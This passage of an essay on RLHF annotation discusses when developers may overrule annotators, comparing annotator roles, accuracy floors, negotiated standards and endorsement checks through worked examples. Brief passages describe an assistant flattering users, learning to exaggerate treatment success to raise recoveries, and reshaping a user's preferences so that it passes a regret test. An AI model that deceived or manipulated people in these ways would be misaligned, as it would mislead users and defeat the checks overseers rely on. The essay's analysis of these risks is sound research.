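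| Regret instead of total reward | Apparent errors by people who judge decisions | A real concern with outcomes | An estimate of the best possible future |
| Models of belief | Effects of false beliefs about the AI or its output | Informed choices that look ignorant | Knowledge of what the annotator believed |
| Better questions and training | Order effects and confusion about the task | Views that the training discourages | Control over how annotators work |
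| Tools | Ignorance and unchecked claims | Close calls, and tastes that the guidelines overrule | Reliable tools and more time per label |

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two armistice answers, and 60 prefer the long one. Of these, 10 chose it because it came first or they were tired, 25 because they didn't know the treaty's date, and 25 because they think comfort matters more to the student than a side remark.

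Swapping the order and letting people rest would change the first 10 labels, and giving them a search engine would change the next 25. The short answer would then win 75 to 25, putting it 1.1 points ahead at β = 1. Weighting the original labels by the judge's estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 also puts the short answer first, but by about 11 points. Both methods correct the mistakes, but the second also gives almost no weight to the 25 people who had reasons for their choice.

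The last stage of training affects how much of what the 25 wanted survives in the assistant. If 20% of the starting model's answers are long and wrong about the treaty, then with λ = 1 that share falls to about 8% under the first method and almost to zero under the second. With λ = 1/3, it falls below 1% under both, so even a careful correction may preserve little of what they wanted. They would gain more if the developer added a third answer that was equally warm but had the right date, since none of them chose the long answer for its mistake.

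## Who may overrule an annotator

Every method of filtering feedback changes how much someone's judgement counts. Whether a developer has the right to do that depends largely on why it hired the annotators. A company that pays people to apply its style guide can correct them freely. But if it invites a cross-section of the public to decide how a chatbot should talk about abortion, it can't discard the answers it dislikes and still say that the public decided.

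*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension role, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. In the evidence role, they help the designers learn about the world or about what a community believes and values. In the authority role, they decide how the system should behave, because they represent the population. Developers seldom say which role they have in mind.

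### One rating in three roles

The Catholic annotator gave a 2 out of 10 to an answer that told an unbeliever to take communion at his sister's wedding. Suppose the developer's own staff would give it an 8.

If the annotator's role is extension, her rating of 2 is a mistake, because the right rating is whatever the staff would give. In Coyne's words, the designers have "no reason at all not to overrule" her. Her reasons matter only if they change the designers' minds.

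If her role is to give evidence, her rating may carry more weight than the staff's on some questions. She probably knows better than they do what the Church asks of wedding guests. If they want to know how Catholics would react to the answer, her rating is one useful data point. If 70 of 100 Catholic annotators also rated the answer below 5, the staff would have learned that most Catholics dislike it, even if they still like it themselves. They can weigh this against other evidence, but ignoring it would be irrational.

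If the annotator's role is authority, her rating counts because of who gave it. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator could have any authority. A group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company has agreed to be bound by them. The annotator therefore gets one vote. If the panel approves the answer by 60 to 40, the majority has outvoted her, but nobody has declared her wrong. If the vote goes the other way, the company has to train its assistant against an answer its staff like. Either way, the company may not remove her from the panel for rating the answer 2.

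One objection is that annotators can't have authority over the company that pays them. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then submit to their decisions. The comparison is only partly reassuring. Laws and courts usually protect such agencies, but annotators have only the company's promise, and a company that dislikes their verdict can quietly recruit another panel.

### Choosing, checking and counting annotators

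Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check them | How to combine their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' labels and with one another | One verdict per item is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | See whether they agree with one another | One verdict per item is usually enough |
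| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't use agreement or the designers' labels | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't use agreement or the designers' labels | Majority rule is a starting point, but fairness may require something else |

A single verdict makes sense for facts because independent errors tend to cancel out. If 11 people each have a 70% chance of getting a date right, their majority is right 92% of the time, though this fails if they all learned the date from the same faulty textbook. When the question is what a community thinks, a single verdict loses information. If 70% of people find a word offensive and 30% don't, the result to record is that split.

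Real projects mix the roles. Coyne describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, which is consistent with extension. But they also asked applicants how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for various groups, which suggests the researchers wanted knowledge they lacked. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, yet discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, where the researchers' opinions could influence the answers.

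These are minor inconsistencies. Coyne is more worried about companies that advertise one role for annotators and use them in another. Suppose a company says that its assistant reflects the judgement of a diverse public, but drops the Catholic annotator because she disagrees with the staff. When the assistant later offends Catholics, the public will seem to share the blame for the company's decision.

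### Splitting the question

Coyne mainly recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. The designers can decide whether an assistant sounds excited or neutral, since there is no correct answer and the company has an interest in how its product talks. Judging whether a medication dose is right requires evidence about facts, and judging whether a song lyric is offensive requires evidence about a community. Coyne would give a representative panel authority over whether the assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, even though there is a fact about who won.

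For the two answers about the armistice, people with a search engine could rate accuracy, and the designers could rate how comforting the tone is. Suppose the short answer gets 10 for accuracy and 3 for comfort, and the long one gets 6 and 9. If accuracy has half the weight, the long answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. If accuracy has 70%, the short one wins by 7.9 to 6.9. Somebody still has to set the weight, and Coyne acknowledges that this raises the question of roles again. Splitting the annotation at least makes the choice explicit, whereas a reward model trained on overall preferences contains a weight that nobody has chosen.

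### A floor that preferences cannot lower

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that some of these decisions should not be left to annotators. They want developers to train AI systems for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. No amount of approval would justify an exception to these limits, and a system that could not answer within them would decline. Within the limits, they welcome variation in conventions such as politeness and in real trade-offs such as individual ambition against duty to family.

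The best argument for overruling annotators is that doing so can serve what they say they want. People ask for accurate and honest AI, then give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A developer who marks down a flattering falsehood therefore overrules a person's momentary reaction in favor of that person's stated goal. Kazeev and Phan add that developers can't avoid overruling somebody. About 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and a system faithful to all existing values would have to accommodate that view. Since developers already exclude some common values, Kazeev and Phan want them to say so openly.

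Under the accuracy floor, the long armistice answer fails because its date is wrong, however many annotators find it comforting, and a warm answer with the right date passes. Nobody has to decide how much comfort would make up for an error. But a strict limit on errors also favours answers that make fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims is free of errors about 90% of the time, and one with two claims about 98% of the time.

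Critics object that the floor is a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan concede that it belongs to a tradition, but reply that each part is judged by something other than popular opinion. Accuracy is judged by the facts, and honesty by the system's own probabilities. Their reply is convincing for a claim like the date of a treaty.

This argument is less convincing for the values Kazeev and Phan most want to exclude. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. An assistant could describe the evidence of harm accurately and honestly, and still help a parent who cares most about obedience to use physical punishment. Competence doesn't rule this out either, because Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines how to measure it. To justify refusing, the developer needs the further moral premise that the child's welfare limits what the parent may ask for. Caste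 segregation raises the same difficulty.

Some of the survey evidence also concerns what people observe rather than what they value. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through connections, but people can report this and still disapprove of it. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe is never justifiable, which is better evidence of what they value.

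The floor would support part of the Catholic annotator's complaint. The assistant told the man that taking communion would harm nobody, but didn't mention that the Church asks unbelievers not to receive it. Leaving that out is a defect even for a reader who thinks the bread is only bread. Her view that he ought to stay in his seat would be among the differences that Kazeev and Phan want to preserve.

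### Standards that people negotiate

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions whether annotators report their preferences at all. Someone who rates how well a response follows an instruction is judging how good it is as a response of that kind, just as a dog show judge can give a poodle first prize without wanting to own one. On this view, ratings are information about a standard for good assistants, and a developer may overrule an annotator who has misapplied it. The people the system affects should negotiate the standard itself.

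This approach only requires people to agree on rules for a particular job, not to rank every outcome on a common scale. Drivers with very different aims in life can likewise agree on which side of the road to use. The approach can also protect people whose interests would be ignored in a vote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could veto a chatbot that reproduces their stories, even if most users would enjoy it. When judging harm, they would sometimes give more weight to the people most at risk, who often know more about the harm.

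Kazeev and Phan reply that negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. If everyone with a voice in a town accepts bribery, the agreed rules may allow it. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards a stronger requirement than agreement, which is that the rules be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. An applicant who lost a job to the minister's nephew could reasonably reject a rule that allows bribes. This is a good answer, but someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, and that judgement serves much the same purpose as Kazeev and Phan's floor.

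People may also fail to agree. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each group have its own system. For other systems, they suggest using the rules that people would hypothetically accept, and hope that negotiators will settle on minimum safety standards. Hypothetical agreement is risky if the developer alone decides what everyone would accept, because the annotators would again be extending the designers' judgement.

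In the wedding example, a Catholic and an atheist might both accept a rule that the assistant should explain what the Church asks of guests, mention how the family may feel, and leave the choice to the man. The original answer breaks this rule, so the annotator was right to mark it down. If she also gave a 2 to an answer that followed the rule, the developer could overrule her by citing a standard she had helped set.

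### Asking evaluators what they endorse

Someone's choices may reflect a value, an addiction or social pressure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every attempt to clean up preferences relies on outside judgements about which influences are distortions. A third approach is to let annotators make those judgements about themselves. A developer could tell an annotator that they pick the longer answer 70% of the time, and ask whether they want the reward model to learn this. The annotator then decides, so nobody has to guess what an ideal adviser would say.

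Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make endorsement one of several conditions on how AI systems may influence people over time. Their condition is

D(interaction, θ_T) ≤ ε,

where θ_T stands for the person's preferences at the end, D measures how much that person would then wish the interaction had gone differently, and ε is the amount of regret allowed. The attraction is that momentary ratings can mislead in both directions. People may regret a holiday that they booked on credit, and be glad of piano practice that bored them at the time.

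But the interaction helps to form the preferences used to judge it. Suppose an assistant praises every plan of the would-be candle-seller for a year. They start avoiding their blunter friends and say at the end that praise was exactly what they needed, so the interaction passes the test by changing the person who grades it.

Kanwal and Tran add other conditions that partly address this. One is that the system must not, on average, increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences. It would catch the flatterer if the user now overestimates the demand for candles, but not if they have merely grown fonder of praise. Another limits how far the system may move people's preferences from a baseline, such as what they would have wanted with minimal intervention:

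sum of the gaps at all times ≤ B, and the gap at each time ≤ δ.

The gap is the distance between people's average preferences with the system and under the baseline. B is the total budget, and δ is the largest gap allowed.

As written, a change uses more of this budget the longer it lasts. If an assistant introduces someone to opera in the first week of a year and their tastes stay one unit from the baseline from then on, that uses 52 units. If another system leaves a person's tastes alone for 50 weeks and then shifts them by one unit, it uses only 2. The budget is therefore weakest just before the final verdict, when a shift would be most useful to a manipulator. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit δ to control the speed of change, but it limits only the size of the gap, so a system could shift a person's tastes by the full δ in one step.

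They present the formulas as a sketch and leave others to choose the baseline and the limits. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention can protect preferences that come from addiction or discrimination.

Developers could ask annotators several times whether they endorse their preferences, including before the interaction and after a long break from it. If an annotator disowns their preference for long answers every time, the developer has a good reason to correct it. Answers that change over time are harder to interpret. Suppose the Catholic annotator reads an assistant's answers about religion for six months, grows relaxed about communion and disowns the 2 she gave. If the views of similar Catholics who did no annotation haven't changed, the work probably changed hers. This still wouldn't show whether her earlier or later view was better.

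### Paternalism towards annotators and users

Paternalism usually means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. Discounting a label is rarely paternalistic towards the annotator, because the annotator is judging an answer for somebody else. The annotator can object that the developer dismissed their view. The user, however, may get what someone else thinks is good for them. People who rate replies to their own questions, as ChatGPT's users do with thumbs-up and thumbs-down, can have both complaints.

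Horter and colleagues, whose method reduces the weight of choices that look biased, warn of paternalism "when we allow an LLM to determine truth despite explicit feedback". They defend the method partly on the grounds that mental shortcuts save people time, while a language model doesn't face the same time limits and people may accept its answers with little questioning. This is a good reason to keep the conjunction fallacy out of an assistant, but it doesn't justify letting a language model decide that a religious scruple is a bias. The method also assumes that a true preference lies behind the choice, which is doubtful for many choices economists have studied.

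Judging an assistant by its results can reward lies, as Kazeev and Phan describe, even though it might seem to avoid these disputes. Suppose a treatment cures 60% of the people who take it. If the assistant says so, 70 of 100 patients take it and 42 recover. If it says that the treatment almost never fails, 85 take it and 51 recover. A system that learns only from recoveries will learn to exaggerate. They compare this with sycophancy, where a system deceives people to win their approval. They therefore require honesty even when lying would produce better results.

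They still allow the assistant to choose its framing and emphasis, as an honest doctor does. The assistant could use that freedom to manipulate, since people can make opposite choices when the same facts are described as lives saved or as deaths. Kazeev and Phan also forbid strategic incompleteness, but emphasising the cures is hard to distinguish from playing down the failures.

*SIGMA* (2026) includes a simpler rule among its principles for an assistant, which is to make the risks clear and then respect the person's choice. This rule works well for the wedding guest but is harder to apply when the risk falls on someone else, such as a child whose parent asks about punishment. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks who has standing to define what is good for people. It names individuals, communities, companies and democratic institutions as candidates but leaves the question open.

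### Letting evaluators reject the correction

A developer could show annotators each correction so that none of them are overruled without knowing it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a similar method. After an annotator chooses between two answers, the system lists in plain language what it would infer from the choice, and the annotator confirms or edits each statement. The late-shift annotator might see "You prefer longer answers" and change it to say that length didn't matter but reassurance did, a distinction that choices alone could never reveal.

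The edits influence the fitted model but don't fully determine it. The method looks for preferences that fit the person's choices, stay close to what the person said about them, and don't rely on very large weights. An annotator who denies caring about length but keeps choosing the longer answer can therefore still get a positive score for length. A real right of rejection would have to fix that score at zero.

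Showing annotators each proposed correction and letting them reject it would answer much of the worry about paternalism. At 30 seconds each, though, checking 100,000 comparisons would take about 830 hours. A developer could save most of that time by showing annotators only the corrections that would change which answer is preferred.

Giving annotators a veto over every correction would also preserve some errors. Some annotators would stand by answers that commit the conjunction fallacy, like the participants who defended their wrong answers about the half-covered cards. The developer could limit the veto to questions of value and have someone else review disputes about facts, but, as Skywork found, it isn't always clear whether a question is about values or facts.

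Annotators might also confirm a plausible inference that was never true of them, since Wu's participants often defended choices they hadn't made. A developer could test for this by adding a few invented inferences. If annotators confirm those nearly as often as the real ones, their consent to a correction is weak evidence that it is right.

The effect of an annotator's rejection should depend on the annotator's role. If the annotator is giving evidence, the developer should treat the rejection as more evidence and ask for the reasons. If a representative panel has authority, the panel should settle the dispute. The Catholic annotator would presumably reject any note that attributed her rating of 2 to bias. A company that hired her to extend its staff's judgement could still set the rating aside, but it would have to tell her and couldn't present the result as her opinion.
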